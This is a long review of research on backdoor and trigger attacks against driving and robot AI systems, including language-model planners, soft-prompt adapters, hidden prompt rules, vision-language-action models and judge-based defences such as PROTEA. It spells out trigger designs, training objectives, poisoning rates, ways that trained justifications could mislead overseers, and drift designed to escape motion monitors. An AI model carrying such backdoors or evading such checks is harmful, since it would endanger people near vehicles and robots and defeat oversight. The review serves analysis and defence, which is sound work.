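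The argument that follows the formula is less useful to an overseer. A language model wrote the justifications in the training data, with instructions to make them coherent, and the planner learned to produce similar ones. Because the attacker trained the reasoning as well as the decision, the reasoning may not reflect what caused the decision, and it could persuade an overseer who only judges whether it sounds reasonable. It is safer to check the decision against the facts, such as whether the planner is about to accelerate toward an obstacle. That check doesn't require the reasoning text, and in a moving car software would have to do it.

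Filtering the input is less effective. When Jiao and colleagues removed the ten most unusual words from each street description, the phrase attack's success rate fell from 100% to 24%, but normal accuracy fell from 74% to 64% and each decision took nearly eight times as long. The scene attack still succeeded 76% of the time, because "grey", "rubbish" and "bin" are ordinary words.

### A football in front of the camera

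When a planner works directly from camera images, the trigger can be an object in the scene rather than text. BadVLMDriver, an attack by Ni and colleagues, makes a vision-language model recommend sudden acceleration or braking when a chosen object appears in the image. They tested a football, a balloon, a traffic cone, a rose and a fire hydrant. On recorded street images with the object edited in, a backdoored LLaVA-1.5 recommended acceleration in 65.2% of cases with the football and 89.5% with the balloon.

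Their real-world test used photographs they had taken themselves or found online: 25 with a football, 25 with a cone and 100 with a person holding a balloon. The 92% success rate for the red balloon comes from these photographs. It shows that the model recognises a real balloon at different distances, but a car's conventional planner might still refuse the model's advice.

The backdoored models also gave the dangerous advice on up to 3.7% of images without the trigger. With LLaVA-1.5, the rate was 1.1% when the trigger was a balloon and the advice was to accelerate. If a car consulted that model once a second, the model would recommend accelerating without the trigger about every 90 seconds, which a short test drive would reveal.

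Ni and colleagues almost completely removed the football backdoor by training the model further on 3,000 clean images from a public dataset. That is a small amount of data for a carmaker, though they consider the method infeasible for companies that rely on other firms' models, because it takes about as much work as fine-tuning a backdoor-free model. The method's unreliability is a stronger objection. In the highway test by Jiao and colleagues, further clean training only reduced the phrase attack's success rate from 100% to 58%.

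### A poisoned adapter

A robot can also send its requests to a large model that runs on a central server and that an attacker can't alter. The robot's developer can adapt the model to one kind of work by training a soft prompt, a short series of vectors that the robot puts in front of every request. The vectors have the same form as the ones that represent words, but they don't correspond to any words, so nobody can read them.

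Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, a study from Binghamton University, hid a backdoor in this small adapter. If F is the model on the server, P is the soft prompt, x is the request, τ is a trigger word and ⊕ means joining the pieces together, then

F(P ⊕ x) = a normal plan

F(P ⊕ x ⊕ τ) = the attacker's plan

F is the same in both lines and contains no backdoor, so inspecting the server's model would reveal nothing.

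The triggers are invented words, such as "herical" and "Imposedolis", selected by an optimisation procedure. Al Nahian and colleagues tested two triggers on each of seven language models and measured attack success rates between 97.3% and 100%. These rates include partial credit, so if the attacker's plan is to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand, a plan with only the first two steps counts as two-thirds of a success. Even at a rate of 97.3%, at least 92% of the plans contained all three steps.

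The backdoored planners performed about as well as clean ones when no trigger was present. In a home simulator, the backdoored Llama-2-7B's plans achieved their goals 70.7% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the clean model.

An attacker might want several trigger words, in case someone discovers one. With ten hand-picked triggers, however, the model started to treat almost any strange word as a trigger, and other words set off the attack in up to 71.6% of cases. The optimised triggers reduced this to 2.5%. A tester who adds random nonsense words to ordinary requests could therefore catch an attack that uses hand-picked triggers but would probably miss one that uses optimised triggers.

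Someone who can add a word to a robot's instructions could also order it to do harm directly, but a trigger word looks like a typing error to a person or a filter. In a demonstration by Al Nahian and colleagues on a real robot arm, the instruction was "serve apple herical". The robot planned to put the apple on a cutting board, find the knife, grab it and cut a toy hand. They show one such run and give no success rate for the hardware.

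### Vetoing a plan before anything moves

The planner writes the last step of that plan in plain words before the arm moves, so an overseer can read it first. This is the main safety advantage of a planner over a model that outputs motions directly, where an overseer has to predict from numbers alone where the arm will go.

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence from the same research group, uses this advantage. A second language model, which the defender has to trust, acts as a judge. PROTEA first removes objects not involved in the plan from the description of the home. The judge then checks each action in turn, given the earlier actions and the current state of the objects. If it finds the action safe, another call to the model works out what the action would change and updates the description. Otherwise, the robot stops.

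The running record allows the judge to detect harm that no single step reveals. Suppose a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with unrelated chores in between. The judge can detect the danger of serving the coffee only if the record includes what was in the cup.

To test this, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful behaviour into copies of them. In the easy cases the harmful steps were consecutive, while in the hard ones at least five harmless steps separated them. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method where the judge reads the whole plan at once. "Caught" is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and "correct alarms" is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

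| Judge | Whole plan: caught | Whole plan: correct alarms | PROTEA: caught | PROTEA: correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these three models, the more elaborate method, PROTEA, did not catch meaningfully more harmful plans and raised many more false alarms. For example, the judges flagged a robot for walking towards a bin, or for switching on a light after switching off another. PROTEA did help three other models, which missed many more harmful plans when they read everything at once. Phi-4, the weakest, caught only 50.7% that way.

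False alarms matter more in a real home than in this test, because almost all real plans are harmless. If half the test plans were harmful, the table implies that the judges stopped 3% to 10% of harmless plans when they read the whole plan, and 22% to 43% with PROTEA. An owner whose robot stopped that often would probably switch the judge off.

The hardest harm to detect was the loss of important items, such as keys or a phone thrown in the bin. Whether this is harmful depends on what the owner values, and the actions look like tidying. The test doesn't include the plans from *MuTRAP*, and none of its six categories of harm covers direct injury to a person with a tool. A judge that detects bleach in a cup would very likely detect "cut hand", but the researchers haven't shown this. Their real-robot demonstration shows an arm carrying out a harmful plan and throwing away medicine, but it doesn't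 show PROTEA stopping such a plan.

Instead of using a judge, a defender can write formal rules and reject any plan that breaks them. Altaweel and colleagues object that such rules take expert work and often don't carry over to new settings. It is easy to write a rule against cutting people, but harder to write one that distinguishes rubbish from valuables.

### When the harm enters after the plan

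All of these checks assume that the robot will do what the plan describes. *TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that violates this assumption. In the paper's robot system, GPT-4-turbo breaks an instruction into steps and passes the names of the objects to a vision model, which locates them for the arm. The attacker, a contractor who assembles the system, inserts an extra module between the planner and the vision model. This module alters the names when the camera shows a trigger object, such as a yellow CD, and otherwise passes them on unchanged.

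The planner's list of steps stays the same, so a judge that read it would see a sensible plan to put rubbish in a bin, while the vision model looked for something else. To catch the attack, the judge would have to recheck the object names after the extra module or compare the arm's destination with the plan.

Wang, Pan and colleagues tested 18 instructions on a real UR3e arm with four vision models, and repeated the tests three times. They also ran the attack on four other robot systems in simulation. The table gives average attack success rates.

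| Change to the object names | "Put rubbish in bin" becomes | Real arm | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the objects | Put bin in rubbish | 35% | 86% |
| Repeat the first object | Put rubbish in rubbish | 56% | 86% |
| Insert the attacker's object | Put rubbish in white person | 44% | 90% |

These versions use GPT-4o as the extra module, with the rule written in its instructions. An earlier version used a small model fine-tuned on the researchers' own photographs and succeeded only 17% of the time on the real arm.

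The lower rates on the real arm may reflect the arm's own limitations rather than a failure of the trigger. Without any attack, the arm completed only 59% of its tasks on average, and an arm that can't find the bin can't carry out the attacker's task either. With the best vision model, it completed 89% of its normal tasks and inserting the attacker's object worked 83% of the time, compared with 31% and 0% with the worst model. A more capable robot would therefore be easier to misuse. The simulated systems were different robots with different software, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of moving from simulation to hardware.

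GPT-4o also sometimes mistook a blue bin or a blue umbrella for the blue block that was supposed to trigger the swap.

### A rule in the robot's instructions

*Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequence of the robot's own past actions as the trigger, so nobody has to place or say anything to activate it. A simulated robot dog has to find its way out of a room. At each step, a language model receives a summary of the LiDAR data and a list of recent moves, and outputs one command. The supplier has added a sentence to the model's hidden instructions telling it to stop if the recent moves include turning clockwise, stepping right and stepping left, in that order.

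The robot failed to leave the room within four minutes in 269 of 270 triggered trials, which covered three language models, three robots and three rooms. In the remaining trial, it had escaped before the attack began. Without the trigger, the robot got out in 240 of 270 trials. The experiment didn't include a controller without the hidden sentence for comparison, so it's unclear whether the sentence contributed to the 30 failures.

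In these trials, Obidov and colleagues wrote the trigger moves into the robot's list of past moves after 20 steps, rather than having the robot perform them. The results therefore show, unsurprisingly, that language models follow a simple conditional instruction, but not how often the trigger would occur in practice. If the robot chose randomly among its six possible commands, any particular sequence of three would come up about once in 216 steps. A robot with a goal has little reason to step right and then straight back, so the real rate is probably lower. The attacker can control when the trigger occurs only by arranging obstacles that force the robot to make those moves. The paper mentions collisions as a possible harm, but the experiments only tested stopping.

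It's debatable whether this is a backdoor. Nobody trained the rule into the model, which correctly follows the instructions it receives. Anyone who can see the instructions can read the rule and delete it, unlike a rule stored in the weights or in a soft prompt. The same is true of the plain-language versions of *TrojanRobot*.

A rule that the supplier hides in the planner's fixed instructions before deployment can reasonably be called a backdoor in the controller, though not in the language model. The instructions are part of the policy, and a buyer who can only send requests and receive commands can't distinguish the rule from one in the weights. Attacks like the one in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), where text in the robot's surroundings enters the planner's input, are different because the attacker supplies the malicious text while the robot is operating.

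The distinction matters mainly for the defence. Obidov and colleagues suggest that the company hosting the model could scan suppliers' instructions for suspicious conditions, but this would not detect a rule in the weights. They also suggest occasionally clearing the list of past moves, which could remove the trigger before it is complete but might make the robot repeat its mistakes.

A judge like PROTEA would have little evidence here, because the model outputs one command at a time and "stop" is a normal command for a robot. There is no multi-step plan to check in advance, so even though the commands are in words, vetoing them is almost as hard as vetoing the output of a model that controls the motors directly.

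## What a trigger can make a vision-language-action robot do

Unlike a language-model planner, a vision-language-action model (VLA) moves the arm without writing out a plan first, so the first sign of a triggered backdoor is usually the movement. Some attacks only make the arm miss its target, while others make it ignore the instruction and carry out a different task.

### From camera image to arm movement

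A VLA splits the camera image into small patches and the instruction into pieces of words, then converts each patch or piece into a list of numbers called a token. A large network, usually one that already handles images and text, processes all the tokens together. OpenVLA, for example, builds on a language model with 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 demonstrations on real robots.

For an arm with a gripper, the output is usually seven numbers:

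a = (Δx, Δy, Δz, Δα, Δβ, Δγ, g)

The first three values give the distance the hand should move in each direction, the next three give its rotation, and g opens or closes the gripper. Each movement starts from wherever the hand is at that moment, so errors add up.

Models produce these numbers in different ways. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 steps, treats each step as a token, and predicts the seven tokens one after another, much as a language model writes a sentence. A variant called OpenVLA-OFT outputs the numbers directly. π0, another widely used VLA, uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a movement by following

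dA/dτ = v(A, o, τ)

Here A is the unfinished movement, o is what the robot senses together with its instruction, and τ runs from 0 to 1. The network computes v, the direction in which to change A. During training, it receives mixtures of random noise ε and an expert's movement A₁, and learns to output A₁ − ε, the direction from the noise to the expert's movement. This produces smoother movement than choosing among 256 steps.

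A large network takes time to run, so many VLAs output several movements at once, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the whole chunk before it uses a new camera image.

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm carries out 40 tasks in closed loop, divided into four suites of ten. LIBERO-Spatial varies the positions of the objects, LIBERO-Object varies which object to move, LIBERO-Goal varies what to do with the same objects, and LIBERO-Long has tasks with more steps. Each task has about 50 demonstrations. The rates below are from LIBERO unless the text mentions a real arm.

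### Making the task fail

*TMT* (2026), which proposes a detector for backdoored VLAs, shows three attacks on the same task, in which a robot arm has to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. With BadVLA, the arm moves away from both. With DropVLA, it approaches one of them, but its gripper opens at the wrong moment. With GoBA, it picks up a box that the instruction doesn't mention.

BadVLA gives the attacker the least control, because the backdoor only makes the robot fail. The attacker trains the model on someone else's behalf and works in two stages. The first stage changes only the part of the network that converts images into features. If f is this part, f₀ is the original version, x is a normal input and x′ is the same input with the trigger, the training minimises the average of

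|f(x) − f₀(x)|² − α|f(x′) − f(x)|²

The first term keeps the features of normal inputs unchanged. The second has a minus sign, so it pushes the features of triggered inputs as far away as possible. α sets the balance between the two terms. In the second stage, the attacker freezes this part and trains the rest of the network on clean demonstrations. The rest learns to act well on normal features but is never trained on triggered ones, so its response to them is more or less arbitrary.

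*BadVLA* tested a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick as triggers on OpenVLA in each of the four suites. With the trigger, the robot failed every run in ten of the twelve tests and 95% of runs in the other two. Without it, the backdoored models completed 93.3% to 100% of their tasks. Clean models succeeded at least 93.3% of the time with the same triggers in view, so the triggers alone didn't cause the failures. The backdoor still worked after further training on a different suite, with attack success rates between 71% and 100%.

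The researchers also tried a simpler method, pairing triggered images with random movements in the training data. The resulting model failed even without the trigger. Random movements give the network nothing consistent to learn, so this result doesn't show that an attacker has to control the training. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared random and consistent movements on a real arm, using a different trigger. The robot failed 67.8% to 75.6% of triggered runs after training with random movements, and 88.9% to 92.4% after training with consistent ones.

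An attacker can also change individual bits in a trained model's weights so that the robot fails when a trigger object is in view. In *FlipVLA* (2026), this reduced a VLA's success rate with a red mug in view from 95% to 7.5%. With a blue tetrahedron or a green cube as the trigger, the rate fell below 1%.

### Opening the gripper on cue

*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker control of a single action, opening the gripper. The trigger is a red circle in the corner of the camera image, which appears once the arm has lifted an object. The attack succeeds if the gripper opens within 0.05 seconds. Almost every task involves holding something, so the same backdoor could make the robot drop a cup or a heavy tool, and the attacker times the drop by choosing when to show the circle.

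On OpenVLA, the attack succeeded between 98.7% and 99.8% of the time on average, depending on the poisoning rate. The lowest poisoning rate was 0.31% of episodes, or about one of the 432 training demonstrations. Without the trigger, the backdoored models kept at least 98.5% of the clean model's success rate.

The 0.05 seconds are simulated time and exclude the network's computing time. A real robot in the middle of an action chunk also wouldn't react until it next queried the network, so the delay could be longer.

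The backdoor also worked on tasks outside its training. In 200 triggered runs on LIBERO-Goal, the arm of a model trained on LIBERO-Spatial lifted something in 134 and dropped it in 96.3% of those 134.

Changing the circle's size, shape or transparency made no difference, but moving it from the top left of the image did. The success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5% with the circle in the middle, but only to 85.5% with it in the bottom-right corner. Distance alone can't explain this, because the bottom-right corner is further from the top left than the middle is. The arm and the objects may make a circle in the middle harder to pick out.

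Xu, Li and colleagues used a blue cube as the trigger on a real Franka arm controlled by a VLA related to π0. The cube stayed in one place, but its position in the image changed as the arm moved. The attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials, with 4% of episodes altered. The researchers attribute the low rate to this change in position, which fits the simulated results, but the robot, model and trigger also differed from those in the simulations. They don't report how often the arm dropped objects without the cube.

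### Drifting off course

A dropped object is an obvious failure. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, designed a backdoor that makes the hand drift gradually until it misses. It relies on action chunks. If the backdoor adds a small error δ to each of the K movements in a chunk, the hand ends up off target by

E = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

because each movement starts where the last one ended. An error of 1 mm per movement grows to 5 cm over a chunk of 50. A policy that used a new image after every movement could correct the first millimetre before the second one occurred.

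The trigger was a red dot that appeared in the camera image when the hand came within 15 cm of its target. The attackers altered one demonstration per task, or 2%. They define the attack success rate as the share of normal successes that the trigger prevents:

(success without trigger − success with trigger) / success without trigger

The average was 92.7% for π0 and 93.2% for a smaller model, VLA-Adapter. VLA-Adapter therefore still completed about 6% of its tasks with the trigger. The formula ignores the size and direction of the drift, so in practice it measures task failure, as in BadVLA.

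The attack became much more effective when the chunk length increased from one movement to four, and somewhat more effective beyond that. This only partly supports the explanation, because at 1 mm per movement, a chunk of four adds just 4 mm of drift before the robot uses a new image. The drift must therefore continue from one chunk to the next, and a new image doesn't help much if it also contains the trigger.

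Xu, Shang and colleagues argue that a gradual drift would escape monitors that look for jerky movements, and that people would take it for an ordinary near miss. They support this with a mathematical argument and example pictures, but did not test it against a working monitor. They report a drift of 0.3 m that starts 0.15 m from the target, so some of the misses may have been wide. An abrupt error caused about as many failures as a gradual one, so the smoothness only helps with concealment.

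The trigger would be hard to time outside a simulator. To make a dot appear only during the last 15 cm, an attacker would have to alter the camera feed or show something to the camera at exactly the right moment.

### Choosing how the robot fails

In *SilentDrift*, any failure counts as a success for the attacker. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *TrapVLA*, where the robot has to make a particular mistake. They trained a single model to make four different mistakes: closing the gripper too early, closing it beside the object, opening it too early, and releasing the object beside its destination. A different phrase at the start of the instruction triggers each one. For example, "From the robot's perspective," makes the gripper close too early. The attack succeeds only if the gripper opens or closes within about 3 cm of the position the attacker chose.

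Brief mistakes are hard to train into a model. In one altered demonstration, the trigger phrase is present throughout, but only 23 movements differ from the normal ones. The phrase makes no difference to the correct movement in most training examples, so the network can learn to ignore it. To prevent this, the researchers trained the model on matching examples with and without the phrase and corrected the difference between its two outputs. This method requires control of the training procedure as well as the data.

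The table compares the method with ordinary poisoning, which uses the same kind of phrases but only adds altered demonstrations. Each range covers the four LIBERO suites.

| Mistake | Ordinary poisoning, OpenVLA-OFT | TrapVLA, OpenVLA-OFT | Ordinary poisoning, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes too early | 0–23.4% | 87.8–98.6% | 92.2–98.4% |
| Closes beside the object | 51.6–97.4% | 91.2–99.0% | 85.6–96.9% |
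| Opens too early | 0–1.7% | 95.6–99.4% | 95.8–100% |
| Releases in the wrong place | 58.4–97.8% | 87.2–99.4% | 80.4–97.0% |

On OpenVLA-OFT, ordinary poisoning often changed where the gripper acted but rarely when it acted. On π0.5, a newer relative of π0, ordinary poisoning worked almost as well as the special method, so an attacker might not need to control the training. The researchers suggest that ordinary poisoning works better on π0.5 because a separate part of the network generates its movements by flow matching.

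Another test used π0.5 to control a real six-joint arm that moved an eggplant or a cup. Each of the four mistakes occurred in 28 to 30 of 30 triggered trials. Without a trigger, the backdoored model completed 28 of 30 trials with the eggplant and all 30 with the cup.

An operator would probably mistake a single failure of this kind for ordinary clumsiness. But anyone who checked a log of instructions and outcomes would see that the arm failed nearly every time an instruction began with the same phrase.

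### Giving the robot another task

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes GoBA, an attack that replaces the robot's whole task. The trigger is a box with a toxic warning label. When the box is in view, the robot is meant to ignore its instruction, pick up the box and put it on the right side of the table. The attackers need no access to the model. They only add demonstrations, which made up 10% of the training set. People record these demonstrations by steering the simulated arm. BackdoorVLA, introduced with the *AttackVLA* benchmark, also aims to make the robot carry out a long sequence of actions that the attacker chooses.

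Zhou and colleagues recorded whether the arm left everything alone, tried to move the box without finishing, or completed the attacker's task:

| Suite | OpenVLA fails its own task | OpenVLA tries to move the box but doesn't finish | OpenVLA completes the attacker's task | π0 completes the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 98.9% | 33.0% | 59.6% | 97.9% |
| Goal | 97.5% | 40.6% | 53.0% | 97.0% |
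| Object | 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.1% | 98.1% |
| Spatial | 99.5% | 39.7% | 57.9% | 95.1% |

GoBA's average success rate on OpenVLA is 99.6% when calculated with BadVLA's formula, even though the arm completed the attacker's task only 58.4% of the time. A 100% rate for BadVLA therefore doesn't mean it is a stronger attack than GoBA.

There are many more ways to fail a task than to complete a particular one. Suppose a task has four stages (reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing) and a robot arm gets each stage right half the time. It fails 94% of its tasks, since 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94. If an attacker wanted it to complete a different four-stage task, it would succeed only 6% of the time. Even an arm that gets each stage right 87% of the time completes only 57% of its tasks, which is close to OpenVLA's result with the box.

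The two rates also have different baselines. On LIBERO-Long, the backdoored OpenVLA fails 41.1% of its tasks even without the box, so the box adds only about 58 percentage points to the failure rate. A clean robot would hardly ever move the box to the right side of the table by accident, so nearly all of the 59.6% listed in the table is due to the backdoor. The two effects are therefore about the same size on this suite, even though the percentages are very different.

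It's less clear why π0 follows the attacker's task so much better. Zhou and colleagues point to flow matching, but π0 and OpenVLA also differ in design and original training data. π0 is better at normal tasks too, succeeding 87.3% of the time on LIBERO-Long compared with 58.9% for OpenVLA. As with *TrojanRobot*, a more capable robot may simply be better at carrying out the attacker's instructions.

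The attacker's choice of task is also limited. The attack worked when the altered demonstrations showed the robot picking up the trigger object, but not when they showed it picking up the requested object and putting it somewhere else. Zhou and colleagues found that when the trigger was a knife, the arm completed the attacker's task only 25.6% of the time, because a knife is hard to grasp. In another 59.0% of runs, it tried to pick up or move the knife but didn't finish. A robot that drops a knife is also dangerous, so a low completion rate doesn't necessarily mean low risk.

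### Do pictures make better triggers than words?

Several studies found that visual triggers work better than words. When Xu, Li and colleagues altered 5% of the training episodes, adding the word "carefully" to the end of the instruction made the robot open its gripper every time. When they altered only 0.31%, the word's average success rate fell to 31.2%, while a red circle used as a visual trigger still averaged 98.7%. The word's average comes from three training runs, and their large spread suggests that one model learned the trigger and the other two did not. When they trained a model with both triggers together, removing the word had no effect, but removing the circle reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 1%.

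In preliminary tests for *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues (2026) also found words less effective as triggers. They argue that VLAs depend mainly on camera images and respond only weakly to small changes in the text. This is plausible for tasks where the scene alone shows what to do, since a network can learn them without relying much on the instruction.

The way attackers add the triggers may matter more. In *DropVLA*'s altered demonstrations, the circle appears when the gripper should open, whereas the word is in the instruction from the start, while the arm is still moving normally. The word is therefore a poor signal of when to open the gripper. *TrapVLA* supports this explanation, because its phrases worked reliably once the training focused on the few movements they were meant to change. With ordinary poisoning, visual triggers were no better than words at causing some of the same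 mistakes. On OpenVLA-OFT, they made the gripper open too early in 65.4% of runs on one suite but in no more than 8% on the other three.

A trigger phrase also has to get into the robot's instructions. If an app or voice assistant writes those instructions, a polite opening phrase might be easier to introduce than a red mug.

### A starting pose or an open drawer

Guo and colleagues use the arm's starting pose as the trigger, instead of an object or words. Many VLAs receive the arm's joint angles along with the camera image, so the backdoor can respond to a slightly unusual combination of angles. The attacker might be a maintenance technician who calibrates the arm and leaves it in that pose.

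Guo and colleagues tested a backdoor triggered by the robot's starting pose on a real low-cost arm, with five tasks and five models, altering 10% of the training data. The robot failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of runs that started in the trigger pose. In the same tests, BadVLA's visible trigger caused failure in 54.4% to 76.2% of runs. Guo and colleagues argue that joint angles are more reliable triggers than objects because they stay the same when the light or camera angle changes.

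However, the main results don't include a clean policy that starts in the same pose, so some of the failures may come from the pose itself. On LIBERO, the pose had no consistent advantage over visible triggers. In one case it had no apparent effect, as a backdoored version of ACT, an older type of policy, failed 51.7% of LIBERO-Long runs without the trigger pose and 45.7% with it. The attack makes the robot fail but doesn't give the attacker control over its movement. A simple precaution would be to move the arm to a standard pose before each task, provided that the attacker can't change that pose.

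An and colleagues use the state of an object in the scene, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer, as the trigger. Other triggers include a potted plant in the background or a person in a plaid shirt. The attack changes how π0 generates movements, mainly in the early steps that set the overall direction, so that the arm either freezes in a fixed pose or moves slightly off target. The attacker must control the training.

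The attack success rate is again the share of triggered runs that fail. When the backdoor shifted the robot's movement slightly, triggers such as the cup caused failure in 64.4% of runs on LIBERO-Long, 73.1% on LIBERO-Object, 91.1% on LIBERO-Spatial and 100% on LIBERO-Goal. On LIBERO-Long, the backdoored model also failed in 17.2% of runs without the trigger. Many of the study's rates are multiples of 1/45, which suggests about 45 triggered runs per test, so small differences between rates mean little.

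The backdoor responded to the state of the cup rather than its presence. On LIBERO-Goal, the robot failed at least 95% of the time with the cup upside down, but only about 10% of the time with it upright or on its side. With this kind of trigger, BadVLA's method, adapted to π0, caused failure in only 11.2% and 13.4% of runs on two suites, but 62.2% and 68.9% on the other two. An and colleagues suggest that the image-processing part of the network treats upright and upside-down cups as nearly the same, which makes it hard to separate their features. That doesn't explain why the failure rates were so much higher on the other two suites.

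They also claim that attacks on token-based models can't be applied directly to flow-matching models. But GoBA, which only adds demonstrations to the training data, worked better on π0, a flow-matching model, than on the token-based OpenVLA. In their own tests, an adapted version of BadVLA's method caused failure in at least 95% of runs when the trigger was a white square.

Upside-down cups and open drawers are common in kitchens, as mud is on roads, so the owner would probably trigger the backdoor by accident before an attacker did. The owner might just conclude that the robot was unreliable, though.

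## What an attacker must control, and how well the results replicate

Some attacks on VLAs only require adding demonstrations to a dataset, while others require control of the whole training process. A high success rate is more worrying when the attacker needs less access. There are four main points of entry:

| Point of entry | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
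| Shared demonstrations | Their own demonstrations, and the starting model if it is public | Only the demonstrations |
| Downloaded model or adapter | All the weights before release | The weights, but not the user's later training |
| Outsourced training | The model, the training data and the training process | The data, the training objective and the procedure |
| Simulator | The policy's practice runs | What the policy observes and what its actions bring about |

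*ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an attacker who can only supply training data from one who can edit the weights, for example by publishing a compromised adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model. *BadVLA* assumes that a customer without enough computing power pays another company to train the model. Bit-flip attacks such as *FlipVLA* require access to the finished weights but not to the training.

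If the victim starts from a public model, an attacker who only contributes demonstrations can download a copy and test triggers on it. But the attacker still can't see the victim's other data or control the training.

### How few demonstrations are enough

In the simulated tests by Huang and colleagues, 1% of the training set was five demonstrations out of 500. The robot then completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of triggered runs, averaged over four models. Two earlier attacks, GoBA and BackdoorVLA, averaged between 7.7% and 17.9% with the same share of poisoned demonstrations, depending on the model. Both had done much better in their own studies, where the share was higher:

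| Attack | Tested by | Demonstrations altered | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoBA | Zhou and colleagues | 10% | 58.4% | 97.0% |
| GoBA | Huang and colleagues | 1% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| BackdoorVLA | *AttackVLA* | 4% | 75.4% | 48.2% (π0-fast, a variant) |
| BackdoorVLA | Huang and colleagues | 1% | 10.6% | 17.9% |
| New attack | Huang and colleagues | 1% | 75.3% | 78.3% |

The studies used different objects and target tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. Both older attacks clearly need more than 1%, though.

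An attacker's power depends on more than the poisoning rate. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the model and controls its training. They used this access to tune the trigger object's appearance, then trained the model so that clean and poisoned demonstrations changed separate sets of weights. An attacker with this much control could add more poisoned demonstrations, and would keep the rate low mainly to protect normal performance. A low rate matters most to an attacker who can only contribute data, but that attacker can't use the full method.

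Huang and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately, using OpenVLA-OFT on one LIBERO suite. The full attack succeeded 86.4% of the time. The rate fell to 20.4% with an ordinary-looking trigger, but only to 68.8% with the tuned trigger and a single shared set of weights. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the trigger's appearance, which an outsider with a copy of a public model might also be able to tune. It isn't clear whether the 68.8% version kept the attack's special training objective, so that result doesn't show what an attacker could do with data alone.

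The comparison with the older attacks isn't entirely fair either. On OpenVLA-OFT, the new attack started from a policy that had already learned the clean tasks, while the older ones started from a general model. This may help explain why GoBA's clean success rate on LIBERO-Long was only 58.2%, compared with 90.2% for the new attack.

### Why clean and poisoned examples interfere

Training changes the weights a little at a time, and each example pulls them in the direction that reduces the model's error on that example. A clean demonstration and a poisoned one can show almost the same scene but require different movements, so they often pull in opposite directions. Researchers measure the conflict with the cosine of the angle between the two updates:

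c = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u is the update from clean examples and v is the update from poisoned ones. If c is negative, a step that improves performance on one set of examples worsens it on the other. Huang and colleagues found this conflict in 68% of their measurements during ordinary shared training, with an average c of −0.103. Their method reduced the share to 38%.

A simplified calculation shows why the poisoning rate ρ matters. If both updates have the same length, the backdoor's progress in one step is proportional to

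(1 − ρ)c + ρ

With c = −0.103 and ρ = 0.01, this is −0.092, so the clean examples undo more of the backdoor than the poisoned ones add. With ρ = 0.10, it is +0.007, so the poisoned examples add slightly more than the clean ones undo. In practice, the clean updates shrink as the model learns its normal tasks, and the poisoned examples can then strengthen the backdoor. This may be how *DropVLA* taught a model to open its gripper with only 0.31% of episodes altered.

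Chen, Long and colleagues argue that this interference makes older attacks fail when the attacker can only supply data. In their simulated tests on LIBERO-Spatial, BadVLA's method, adapted to this setting, succeeded only 13.1% of the time, and a simple patch attack only 4.5%. They report that their own attack succeeds more than 80% of the time when it alters 5% of the data, and that a version of it works for an attacker who can only supply data.

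The clean success rate of the older attacks fell to between 4.5% and 17.5%, and it fell similarly in the random-movement test in *BadVLA*. If clean updates had overwhelmed the backdoor, the models should still have done their normal tasks well, so something else in the training probably ruined these policies. Poisoning the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor, as GoBA's results with 10% of the data poisoned show.

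### Repeating the attacks on other models

VLAs encode movements differently, which makes attacks hard to compare. *AttackVLA* reran earlier attacks on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, with 4% of the demonstrations altered. In closed-loop simulation, BadVLA made the robot fail an average of at least 98% of the time on each model. TabVLA, which makes the gripper open, had average success rates between 73.8% and 97.0% with triggers in the image, the instruction or both.

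Huang and colleagues got lower results for BadVLA. With the trigger present, the robot failed 91.2% of its tasks on OpenVLA and 66.7% on π0.5. In the same scenes, clean models failed 32.3% of tasks on OpenVLA and 5.9% on π0.5, so the backdoored models' failure rates were about 60 percentage points higher in both cases.

In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy reproduced four attacks on SmolVLA, a much smaller model with 450 million parameters. They scored each attack on 100 recorded frames from each of two robot-arm datasets. The table shows how often the model's output matched the attacker's target, first without the trigger and then with it.

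| Attack | Training data altered | Cube sorting | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Backdoor | 20% | 1% → 86% | 1% → 74% |
| BadVLA | 20% | 0% → 38% | 0% → 82% |
| TabVLA | 2% | 14% → 38% | 44% → 73% |
| SilentDrift | 2% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Syeda and Elmahallawy kept the original papers' 2% rate for TabVLA and SilentDrift but used 20% for the other two attacks, so the table can't show which attack is best. TabVLA's results also look stronger than they are, because many frames matched its target even without the trigger. The trigger added only 24 and 29 percentage points.

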